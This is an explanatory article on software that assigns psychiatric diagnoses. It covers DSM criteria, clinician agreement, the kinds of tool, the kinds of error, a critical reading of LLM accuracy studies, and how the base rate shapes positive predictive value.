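# Automated diagnostic labelling in mental health: wrong labels, overdiagnosis and responsibility for clinical decisions

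## How software comes to assign a psychiatric diagnosis

Automated diagnostic labelling is the use of software to propose or record a patient's psychiatric diagnosis. The label may be a code, an entry on the patient's standing list of conditions, or a few words in a clinical note. Some of the software goes through years of old records, some drafts consultation notes from recordings, and one device tracks where a toddler looks on a screen. Demand for diagnosis has been growing. Among US patients who received medical care, the share with a mental health diagnosis rose from 13.5% in 2019 to 18.9% in 2023, according to insurance-claims figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

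### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

Psychiatrists diagnose mainly from what patients tell them and how patients behave. Two manuals set out the rules: the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), now in its DSM-5-TR edition, and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11).

Major depressive disorder shows how the rules work. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint in a reference service for doctors, lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, physical agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The patient must have at least five within the same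 two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must be a change from how the person was before.

Counting symptoms is the easiest part of diagnosing depression. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important area. The clinician then has to rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a medical condition like an underactive thyroid, or a psychotic disorder. A past manic or hypomanic episode (a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy) also excludes the diagnosis and points to bipolar disorder, even if the patient now looks exactly like someone with depression. Grief or financial ruin can produce sadness, insomnia and poor appetite, and the DSM has no formula for deciding whether a depressive episode is present as well. It calls for "the exercise of clinical judgement". ICD-11 asks for five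 of ten symptoms, but *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* describes its requirements as deliberately more flexible than the DSM's, to allow for cultural differences and informed judgement.

For most psychiatric disorders, no laboratory test can settle the diagnosis. A blood test may count against depression by revealing thyroid disease, but none confirms depression. This may change, as the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes including biomarkers, or measurable biological signs, in later editions of the DSM. Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* notes that biomarkers are not yet validated for routine use.

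### Reference standards and how often clinicians agree

Testing diagnostic software requires a reference standard to score it against. Without a laboratory test, that standard has to be a human judgement. It is sometimes an expert clinician's opinion, but in depression research it is more often an interview with set questions, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), in which a trained clinician can probe the answers, or the shorter and more tightly scripted Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI).

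These interviews are not interchangeable. *Major depression classification based on different diagnostic interviews* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2020) drew on three earlier pooled analyses, which all found that the MINI and another scripted interview, the CIDI, tended to misclassify major depression when compared with the SCID. The same software could therefore score differently depending on which interview the researchers chose, even if it gave the same answers about the same patients. The SCID is a more careful interview, but a second careful interviewer may still interpret the patient's answers differently.

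The usual measure of how far two interviewers agree is Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts what chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters a great deal when a disorder is rare. In *Persian Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview*, 170 patients had both a MINI and a SCID interview, and on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) the results matched for 166 of them, or 97.65%. Nearly all of those matches were patients in whom neither interview found PTSD. The MINI found it in four people and the SCID in two, with only one person in common. Two interviews handing out so few diagnoses at random would still match 96.53%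 of the time, which leaves a kappa of 0.32. (With so few cases the estimate is shaky, but it shows why raw agreement can flatter a test.)

The most useful figures on ordinary clinical diagnosis come from the trials that preceded DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that researchers at eleven academic centres assigned each patient at random to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed the patient separately in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then filled in a computerised checklist of criteria. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass kappa, which is closely related to Cohen's kappa, and graded the results in words.

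| Disorder | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Grade given in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58–0.79 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | Very good |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (children) | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 | Good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43–0.66 | Good |
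| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27–0.54 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | Questionable |

If three in ten of a clinic's patients are diagnosed with depression, roughly the rate at the trial sites, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician makes the diagnosis, a second will agree only about half the time. Some of the pooled figures also combine very different results from different sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

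The grades are generous. Before the results came out, the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objected to calling such values acceptable, noting that a study of children's skin lesions had described its own 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, offered a partial defence in Psychiatric News (2012). He said that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so two clinicians may have seen the same patient in different states. The trial report gives overlap between disorders as another explanation. If one clinician records PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three.

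Structured interviews generally produce better agreement between raters, though not always. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a meta-analysis that put agreement between SCID raters at 0.61 to 0.81. For behavioural disorders in preschool children, *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* found agreement of only 0.44 to 0.52.

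Disagreement between clinicians complicates the scoring of software, because a tool that disagrees with one clinician about depression may be wrong or may match what another clinician would have said. The figure of 0.28 should not be treated as the standard that software has to beat. It describes a single interview with a stranger, and the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* (2013) pointed out that the trials did not examine how much more reliable a diagnosis becomes when the same clinician follows a patient over time.

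### The main kinds of tool

Jay Gupta, who helps to lead the FDA's work on neurodiagnostic devices, distinguishes software that aids a clinician's diagnosis from autonomous software, which delivers a diagnosis with no clinician to interpret it (Gupta, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). In many of these tools, the last step is to calculate a score and assign a label if the score is above a threshold. Some can also abstain, or decline to give an answer.

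Some software classifies patients using coded records that a health system already holds: past diagnosis codes, prescriptions, admissions and visit dates. Developers mark which past patients received a particular diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder, then fit a statistical model to the patterns that distinguish them from everyone else. For a new patient, the model produces a probability or a flag. A clinician may see this as an alert, or a care manager as a list of people to call, but the patient usually sees nothing. The weakness of this method is that the training data records whom clinicians diagnosed, so a person who was ill but never reached a psychiatrist is treated as an example of someone without the disorder.

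**Large language models reading notes or interviews.** A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can write a diagnosis from a case description. The description may be a clinician's notes, an interview transcript or a patient's own typed account. The output is prose, often a named disorder with reasons and a few alternatives, and may not include a numerical score. The clinician reads it if the model is part of a records system, but with a public chatbot the patient reads it, perhaps alone.

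*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests models on the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders, including the minimum number of symptoms, how long they must last, and what separates one disorder from similar ones. To tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression, for instance, a model has to know whether psychotic symptoms ever persisted on their own for at least two weeks. Some of the 24,750 synthetic cases omit the deciding fact, as real notes often do, so the right answer is to keep two diagnoses open. Models had trouble with these cases.

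Speech tools analyse a recording of free conversation or a set task. They measure features such as pitch, speed and pauses, and sometimes word choice. A model turns these measurements into a score for a condition such as depression, and the score typically goes to a clinician.

Eye-tracking is easier to describe exactly because the workings of one device on the US market are public. EarliPoint, an aid to autism diagnosis, shows a child short videos of social scenes while a camera records where the child looks. According to the FDA (2025) clearance documents, software then analyses the gaze data remotely and produces a diagnostic result and three indices, for social disability, verbal ability and non-verbal ability. The clinician collects the results from a web portal. The version described in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), a copy of the FDA's later clearance, covers children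 from 16 months to 7 years and adds a "borderline" result to the original positive and negative.

Another autism aid, Canvas Dx, combines questionnaires for the caregiver and the health professional with scored video of the child. According to Innolitics, its result is positive, negative or indeterminate. Gupta also lists computerised attention tests, which measure inattention and impulsivity but produce no diagnostic label, so the clinician alone decides whether the patient has a disorder.

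Patients complete **intake questionnaires with automated triage** on a phone or website before seeing anyone. A common choice for depression is the PHQ-9, which has one question for each of the nine DSM symptoms, scored from 0 to 3 by how often the symptom has occurred in the past two weeks. The software adds up the answers, compares the total with a cutoff and directs the person to an urgent call, a therapist's waiting list or a self-help course. The output is a provisional label and a place in the queue. Intake staff and the clinician at the first appointment see it, and the patient may see it before they do. The nine questions cover only the first part of the DSM criteria and leave out past mania, medication and thyroid disease.

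An ambient scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Some products also suggest diagnosis codes. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, and billing staff and the insurer see the code later. Clinicians buy these products mainly to write notes, so they can easily overlook the diagnostic labels. If a patient says "I've been so depressed since the move", the record may end up with a depression code that the patient and clinician never discussed.

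### Four kinds of error

A mother of a newborn might report on an online PHQ-9 that she sleeps badly and is exhausted nearly every day (3 points each), and that on more than half the days she eats poorly and can't concentrate (2 points each). Her total is 10, a widely used cutoff, so the triage software records probable depression. But the label is wrong, because the DSM criteria for major depression require low mood or loss of interest, and she has neither.

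A person who is ill can also be diagnosed with the wrong disorder. For example, a deeply depressed man sees a new doctor. Five years ago he spent ten days barely sleeping, talking without pause and emptying his savings account, but nobody asked about it, so it isn't in his notes. An LLM reading the notes proposes major depressive disorder, and his bipolar disorder is recorded as depression.

A missed diagnosis occurs when the software gives no label to someone who needs one. For example, a two-year-old with autism might watch the test videos much as other toddlers do and get a negative result, leading her parents to cancel her specialist appointment. When the FDA authorised the first autism diagnostic aid of this type, it named delayed treatment as a risk of a false negative.

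Each of these three errors is a misclassification, meaning that the label, or its absence, disagrees with the reference standard. Researchers measure how often such errors occur using sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom the software labels, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software leaves unlabelled. Low sensitivity means many missed diagnoses. In EarliPoint's main study of younger children, for example, the device gave a positive result to 157 of the 221 children whom experts had diagnosed with autism and a negative result to 205 of the 254 whom they had not. When a tool chooses among several disorders, researchers calculate these figures for each disorder separately, so the man with bipolar disorder counts as a missed diagnosis for one disorder and a false label for the other.

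When software labels a patient, the clinician wants to know how likely the label is to be correct. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of assigned labels that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the people assessed who have the disorder. If a tool is moved from a specialist clinic, where the disorder is common, to a general practice, where it is rare, a larger share of its labels will be false even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

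None of these measures picks up overdiagnosis, a diagnosis that meets the formal criteria but brings the patient no net benefit. Suppose a student's relationship ends, and for sixteen days he is miserable, sleeps and eats badly, can't concentrate, blames himself and misses his classes. He has had five symptoms for more than two weeks, with clear impairment, so the software labels him with major depressive disorder. A trained interviewer using the SCID would very likely agree, and an accuracy study would then count the label as correct. A month later he is fine, without treatment, but the diagnosis is still in his record. The criteria leave room for such cases because, according to the field-trial editorial, they cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to many people in the general population who never seek treatment. To find out whether the label did him any good, researchers would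 have to follow people like him, with and without the label, and compare how they fared.

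## Judging what the accuracy studies show

Published accuracy figures for large language models in psychiatry range from about 40% to more than 85%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers gave the models to read. A teaching case includes every relevant fact, while a recorded interview may leave out most of them. In an admission note, a psychiatrist has already sorted the facts. The figures also mix different measures (positive predictive value, sensitivity and plain accuracy), so a higher figure doesn't always mean a better tool.

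### Textbook vignettes

The easiest test uses *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a book of teaching cases with the correct diagnoses supplied separately by each case's author. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance*, tried three OpenAI models on 93 of these cases: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When the researchers simply asked for the diagnoses, GPT-4o did best. It found 76.7% of the diagnoses the authors had intended, but only 40.4% of the labels it gave were correct, or about three wrong labels for every two right ones. (The paper calls this overdiagnosis, but these are misclassifications, because the patient in the book doesn't have the disorder.)

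The researchers then stopped asking for a diagnosis. They took the decision trees in a professional handbook, which clinicians use to rule disorders in or out, and turned each branch into a yes-or-no question about the case, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. The answers led step by step to a diagnosis. GPT-4o's PPV rose to 65.3%, while its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. That fall could have been due to chance, but the trees significantly reduced sensitivity in four of the study's six experiments. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medicines, and misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers used one portion of the cases to fix such problems with the questions' wording, and measured performance on the rest.

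*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), a second study from the same group, tested four newer models on 106 cases from the book. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly, while o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated intermediate reasoning first. The study also tested each model with a check called self-verification. Software showed the model its own diagnoses two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other. It then dropped any diagnosis that the model judged to be explained by another. Sensitivity stayed between 0.73 and 0.82 across all models, with and without the check. PPV ranged from 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without the check to 0.78 for o3-pro with it.

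The check helped the weaker models much more than the best one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it removed 54 false labels and only 3 correct ones. With o3-pro, it removed 8 false labels and 9 correct ones, so a clinic already using that model would have gained very little. Using a better model also helped more than adding the decision trees. Without any special prompting, GPT-4o had a PPV of 40% in the first study and o3-pro had 76% in the second. The two studies didn't use exactly the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to all seven models.

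One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and every model gave that patient at least one. The test was biased towards this error, because the prompt described every patient as having "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". Self-verification couldn't correct the error, because it needs two candidate diagnoses to compare and stops when only one is left.

Even with a fairer prompt, one healthy person would be far too few to estimate specificity. A score of zero out of one is compatible with a true specificity of anything from 0 to 97.5%. Suppose two models give identical answers on the other 105 cases, but one gives healthy people no diagnosis while the other diagnoses all of them with an adjustment disorder. Their results on this test would differ by only one case. In a general practice, where many patients have no psychiatric disorder, the second model would give every one of those patients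 a false diagnosis. The false labels that vignettes reveal are mostly extra or mistaken diagnoses for people who are ill.

The test cases may also have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Sarma checked for this by giving each model the opening of a case, either three sentences or half the text, and asking for the exact sentences that came next. No model reproduced a single sentence. That makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, though a model could still have learned a case's diagnosis from a discussion of the book.

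Both studies probably overstate the models' accuracy. The vignettes contain more complete information than a clinic usually has, and the second study's matching rules resolved doubtful cases in the models' favour. Karthik Sarma, who led the work, told Dolan he would expect performance to be "much worse in the real world".

### Synthetic cases

Newly generated cases avoid the contamination problem. For *MENTALBENCH*, three LLMs wrote cases from diagnostic rules that a psychiatrist had checked, and two experts rated a sample of 220 for realism and validity. There are four types of case. The first is a tidy clinical summary, and the second is a patient's own account with some of the evidence missing. In the other two, the symptoms fit two similar disorders, and the fact that would distinguish them is either included or left out. A model scores only if it picks every correct option, and no others,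 from a list of four.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 62.69%, just ahead of GPT-5.1. It was right on 94% of the summaries and 91% of the patients' accounts. It was also right on 75% of the cases that included the deciding fact, but on only 15% of those that lacked it, because it usually gave one diagnosis when the evidence supported two. Many open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had the opposite fault. Qwen 3 8B was right on 55% of the cases that lacked the deciding fact, but on only 2.5% of those that included it, where it failed to rule out the alternative diagnosis.

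When the researchers then told the models that each decided case had only one right answer, all the models did well. They could pick the best candidate, but they couldn't tell from the evidence how many diagnoses to give, and in a clinic nobody can supply that number in advance. The overall ranking favours models that commit to a single diagnosis, because the benchmark has twice as many decided cases as undecided ones.

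Most of the models' confusions were ones that clinicians would recognise. The models mixed up major depression with adjustment disorder and with bipolar disorder, and had particular trouble with persistent depressive disorder, whose diagnosis depends on how long the low mood has lasted. They also confused schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and psychotic bipolar disorder with one another.

### Life stories and recorded interviews

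*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of 50- to 70-minute life-story interviews in Polish, in which people spoke in their own words rather than in diagnostic criteria. Three transcripts came from patients with borderline personality disorder (unstable emotions, relationships and sense of self), three from patients with narcissistic personality disorder, and one from a healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The study ran sixteen models and model variants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on every transcript three times. Six other clinicians, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, read each transcript once.

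The clinicians named the right diagnosis 51.4% of the time. Twelve of the sixteen models scored 57.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4%. Reporting this as AI beating psychiatrists would be misleading, because a model can score 57.1%, or four cases out of seven, by recognising the three borderline patients and the healthy volunteer and missing every narcissistic patient. Taken together, the models came close to this pattern, identifying 97.9% of the borderline cases and 3.5% of the narcissistic ones. They also gave the borderline label to people who didn't have the disorder, so only 72.7% of their borderline labels were correct. The clinicians identified a third of the narcissistic cases and two thirds of the borderline cases, and all of their borderline labels were correct.

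The researchers suggest that models avoid "narcissistic" because the word is an insult. They may be right, but three patients are too few to establish it. The clinicians' judgements are also a weak standard for comparison, because the clinicians hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.11) and worked from transcripts, without the chance to ask questions.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and includes healthy participants, which the vignettes lack. Its 555 participants each gave two interviews. One was the SCID, which supplied the reference standard. In the other, interviewers asked about the person's life, such as what they had done the day before or a time when they had felt rejected, but never asked directly about symptoms. Llama 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini read only the interview about the person's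 life. For one disorder at a time, they wrote a short rationale and then answered yes or no.

The best accuracy for depression was 86%, which sounds good until one notices that 85% of the participants weren't depressed.

| Disorder | Share of participants who had it | Accuracy of the best model | Accuracy of giving everyone the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85.4% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 81% | 77.5% |
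| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73.0% |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 65% | 51.7% |

For anxiety, software that labelled nobody would have been more accurate than every model. It would also have missed everyone with anxiety, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean the models' answers were worthless. On a correlation measure that gives no credit for giving everyone the same answer, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

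To examine why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases, Zhu and colleagues also counted certain words in its rationales. For anxiety and PTSD, the rationales for missed cases contained more symptom words than those for cases it caught. The rationales for missed anxiety cases also contained more words about coping, support from others and managing daily life. They interpret this to mean the model detected the symptoms but discounted them because the person seemed to be getting by. On this interpretation, it could easily miss a firefighter who has nightmares but also a steady job and a supportive wife.

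The model could plausibly overlook symptoms that participants describe, but the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. The counts come from the model's rationales, not from what the participants said, and a keyword count alone can't distinguish "reports hopelessness" from "no hopelessness". In the paper's example of a negative rationale, low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and hopelessness appear only in a statement that there were no clear reports of them. If many rationales read like that, symptom words would be common in the cases where the model answered no. Finding out how often the model overlooked a symptom would require checking the transcripts.

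### Why some studies find too many diagnoses and others too few

LLMs appeared to assign too many diagnoses in the vignette studies and too few in the interview study. Differences between the two kinds of text explain part of this. Details in a teaching case are included because they matter clinically, so a case about PTSD may also mention insomnia, low mood and heavy drinking, each of which can prompt another label. An interview about someone's life is mostly about everyday matters. A participant might have described flashbacks in the SCID interview but not in the life interview, in which case no human or LLM reading the life interview could have found them.

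The studies also used different prompts. Sarma described the patient as ill and asked for a list of diagnoses, and each diagnosis listed was another chance for error. In the interview study, the researchers asked about one disorder and allowed "no" as an answer.

The contrast is also partly an illusion, because the analysis of GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales compared only people who had the disorder and so could reveal only missed diagnoses. The same benchmark also produced many false labels. GPT-4o Mini was right about anxiety in 49% of participants, so it was wrong about roughly 283 of them. Only 150 participants had an anxiety disorder, so at least 130 of those errors must have been false labels.

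An October 2026 study suggests that whether the software flags too many people or too few depends heavily on its setup. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open-weight models with different prompt wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 versions of a depression rater. All 880 rated the same 189 recorded interviews, and their ratings were compared with each participant's own score on the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. About 30% of participants scored at or above the cutoff of 10, but the share the software flagged ranged from none to all, depending on the version.

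Many of these versions did respectably on the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But per 100 people, of whom 30 were above the cutoff, the Qwen version flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version flagged 80 and missed one. A researcher would have concluded that LLMs overlook depression if they had happened to choose Qwen, or that LLMs flag far too many people if they had chosen Mistral.

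Among versions with an AUC of at least 0.70, two picked at random disagreed on an average of 40% of participants. Some of the disagreement had trivial causes. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Converting one model to a compressed file and running it with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. A supplier could easily make a change like that without considering it a clinical matter.

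Lin found that resetting each version's cutoff, using the questionnaire scores of 40 local participants, raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut the share of people for whom versions gave opposite answers from 40% to 20%. This is a real improvement, but giving nobody the label would have been right about 70% of the time. Checking whether a version's answers were consistent from one symptom to the next could not replace testing it against local participants' scores, because this consistency was unrelated to accuracy across the 880 versions.

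The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire, not a diagnosis, so some of the "errors" may have been correct readings of people who under-reported their symptoms. The named models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models ranked people better, but the share they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points between set-ups.

### Hospital records

The largest test on real records comes from China. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients at six centres. They removed the admission diagnosis from the notes and asked each model for the single most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, came close in 16.3% and was wrong in 12%. The other two models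 were within three percentage points of it. Results barely varied between centres, which is encouraging because a tool that works in one hospital often does worse in another.

GPT-4 did best on substance use disorders (85.6% exact) and schizophrenia and related disorders (77.2%). It did worst on behavioural and emotional disorders that begin in childhood, including ADHD, at 44.9%. Accuracy was 61% in patients under 18 and 78.9% in those aged 60 or over. Sun and colleagues think older patients have longer, more stable histories and fuller notes. The category that includes autism had only eight patients. GPT-4 identified all eight, but about seven in ten of the labels it gave in that category were wrong.

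The patients were real, but a psychiatrist had already done the hardest part of the work by taking their history, examining their mood, thinking and insight, and recording the findings in the notes. A doctor who suspects schizophrenia asks about hearing voices and writes down the answers, so the note still suggests a diagnosis after someone deletes its name. Some notes also mentioned drugs. Lithium points strongly to bipolar disorder and clozapine to schizophrenia, and the researchers accept that such clues may have raised the score.

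The selection of patients probably improved GPT-4's results too. The researchers started with 12,819 records and excluded 2,896, more than a fifth, because the record was incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear, but unclear cases are the ones where clinicians would most want help. The remaining patients all had a psychiatric disorder serious enough for admission, so the study can measure how often GPT-4 confused one disorder with another, but not how often it would diagnose a disorder in a healthy person. The study also had no human comparison, such as how often the admitting doctors' own diagnoses matched the discharge diagnosis, so it's hard to tell whether 71.7% is good.

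### Software that does the interviewing

In all of these studies, someone else had gathered the information. An intake tool has to gather it from the patient, and it can fail by not asking the right question.

*WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) shows why the choice of test patients matters. It describes a system in which one software agent works through DSM-5 criteria and another phrases the questions kindly. The paper reports 85.6% accuracy across depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety, and describes this as close to the range reported for psychiatrists. But the simulated patients came from the same map of DSM-5 disorders that guides the system's questions. In the 180 sessions with "real users", six people with backgrounds in computing retold the invented patients' stories in their own words, and nobody in the study was seeking help for their own symptoms.

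In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on interviews with simulated patients. They then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 scenarios, once with the trained version and once with the original. A separate panel of psychiatrists, who didn't know which version they were judging, rated the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of the trained version's interviews and 33.3% of the original's. The trained version may have done better largely because it kept asking questions, typically taking 60 turns in a conversation compared with the original's 8. Even so, the trained version left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated intakes. No clinician interviewed the same "patients", so the study doesn't show how the 68.3% compares with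 human performance.

*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* compares an AI-led interview with standard rating scales. The interview matched participants' diagnoses more closely than the scales did for major depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder, and about as closely for five other conditions, including PTSD and ADHD. But the study relied on participants' own reports of what a clinician had diagnosed. People who have lived with a diagnosis may also describe themselves in its terms, which would make them easier to classify than someone being assessed for the first time.

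Some intake tools are already in routine use. In England, several NHS Talking Therapies services, which mainly treat depression and anxiety, take self-referrals through a chatbot called Limbic Access. Before the first appointment, it collects patients' answers to the PHQ-9 and a similar anxiety questionnaire, along with other details. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, the chatbot also uses machine learning to infer the patient's most likely diagnoses and places a referral report in the electronic record.

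The evidence from these services covers many people who wanted treatment. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes a pilot with 7,176 patients before the commercial launch. Some of the paper's authors developed and sold the product. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* summarises an evaluation in which patients who used the chatbot had shorter waits, dropped out less often and recovered more often than those who came by the usual route.

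Those outcomes matter more to patients than a score on vignettes, but they don't measure how often the inferred diagnosis was right. Having the questionnaires ready in advance could speed up a service whatever the label, and people who choose a chatbot may differ from people who don't. To test the labels, a service would need clinicians to diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the chatbot's report, then compare their diagnoses with the chatbot's.

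In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Johnson (2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose LLMs published up to March 2026. Only 7 collected new data as the model ran, while 37 used vignettes or simulations and 22 used existing data. Of the 29 studies on screening and diagnosis, 2 collected new data, and the one that compared a GPT-based depression screen with clinical diagnosis was very small.

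The review's pooled figures for GPT-4, which a buyer may well see in a sales presentation, are a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.77. They combine just four estimates, for conditions as different as depression, PTSD and suicide risk. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, runs from 0.02 to 1.00 for sensitivity and from 0.10 to 0.99 for specificity. The pooled figures are therefore almost no help in predicting how GPT-4 would perform in a particular clinic.

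### How far old results apply to new models

None of these studies tested the flagship models on sale in December 2026. The newest model to produce a diagnosis in any of the studies was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The review could pool results only for GPT-4 and its predecessors.

| Study | Main or newest models tested | Cases or people without the disorder in question |
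|---|---|---|
| Sarma | o3-pro, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 | 1 of 106 |
| *MENTALBENCH* | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 24,750 |
| Drożdż and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro | 1 of 7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | 269 of 555 (no current disorder) |
| Lin | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B | about 132 of 189 (below the PHQ-8 cutoff) |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4, GLM-4-Plus | 0 of 9,923 |

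PPV rose sharply from GPT-4o to o3-pro, which suggests that a current model would give fewer false labels on the same vignettes, perhaps far fewer. But a better model can't recover a symptom that the interviewer never asked about, and a higher score on inpatients' notes wouldn't show how the model affects healthy people. A supplier who claims that a new model has solved these problems should be able to produce a test that includes healthy people.

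### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

- Who produced the text that the software read? A result on psychiatrists' notes doesn't carry over to patients typing into a website.
- How many people in the test had no disorder, and how many of them did the software label?
- What score would the software have got by labelling nobody, or everybody?
- Could it answer "no diagnosis" or "not enough information", and did the scoring give credit for that when it was the right answer?
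- Which patients did the researchers exclude, and would the clinic be able to exclude them too?
- Who set the reference standard, and what did they know that the software didn't? If they had seen the software's answer first, the agreement between them means little.
- Did the test use the product as sold, with the same model, prompt, settings and cutoff? If the supplier has changed any of these since, has it repeated the test?
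- Has anyone without a financial interest compared the labels with independent diagnoses, in a service that sees similar patients?

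## Working out how many labels will be false and where to set the threshold

Even with accuracy figures it trusts, a clinic can't estimate how many of its labels will be wrong without knowing how many of its patients have the disorder. Whether those errors are acceptable depends on how much harm a false label does compared with a missed diagnosis.

### How the base rate changes the share of correct labels

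Suppose a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disorder. It labels 80 of the 100 people who are ill and misses 20. It also labels 20% of the 900 who aren't ill, which adds 180 false labels. Only 80 of the 260 labels are correct, so the PPV is 31%. In a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, the same tool does far better:

| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
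|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 400 |
| False labels | 180 | 100 |
| Missed diagnoses | 20 | 100 |
| Correctly left unlabelled | 720 | 400 |
| PPV | 31% | 80% |
| Chance that an unlabelled patient is ill | 3% | 20% |

The general formula divides the correct labels by all the labels:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When a disorder is uncommon, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. At a base rate of 10%, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% lifts the PPV only from 31% to 36%. Raising the specificity to 95% instead lifts it to 64%. (A clinician's review may remove some of the false labels, if the clinician has the time and information to catch them.)

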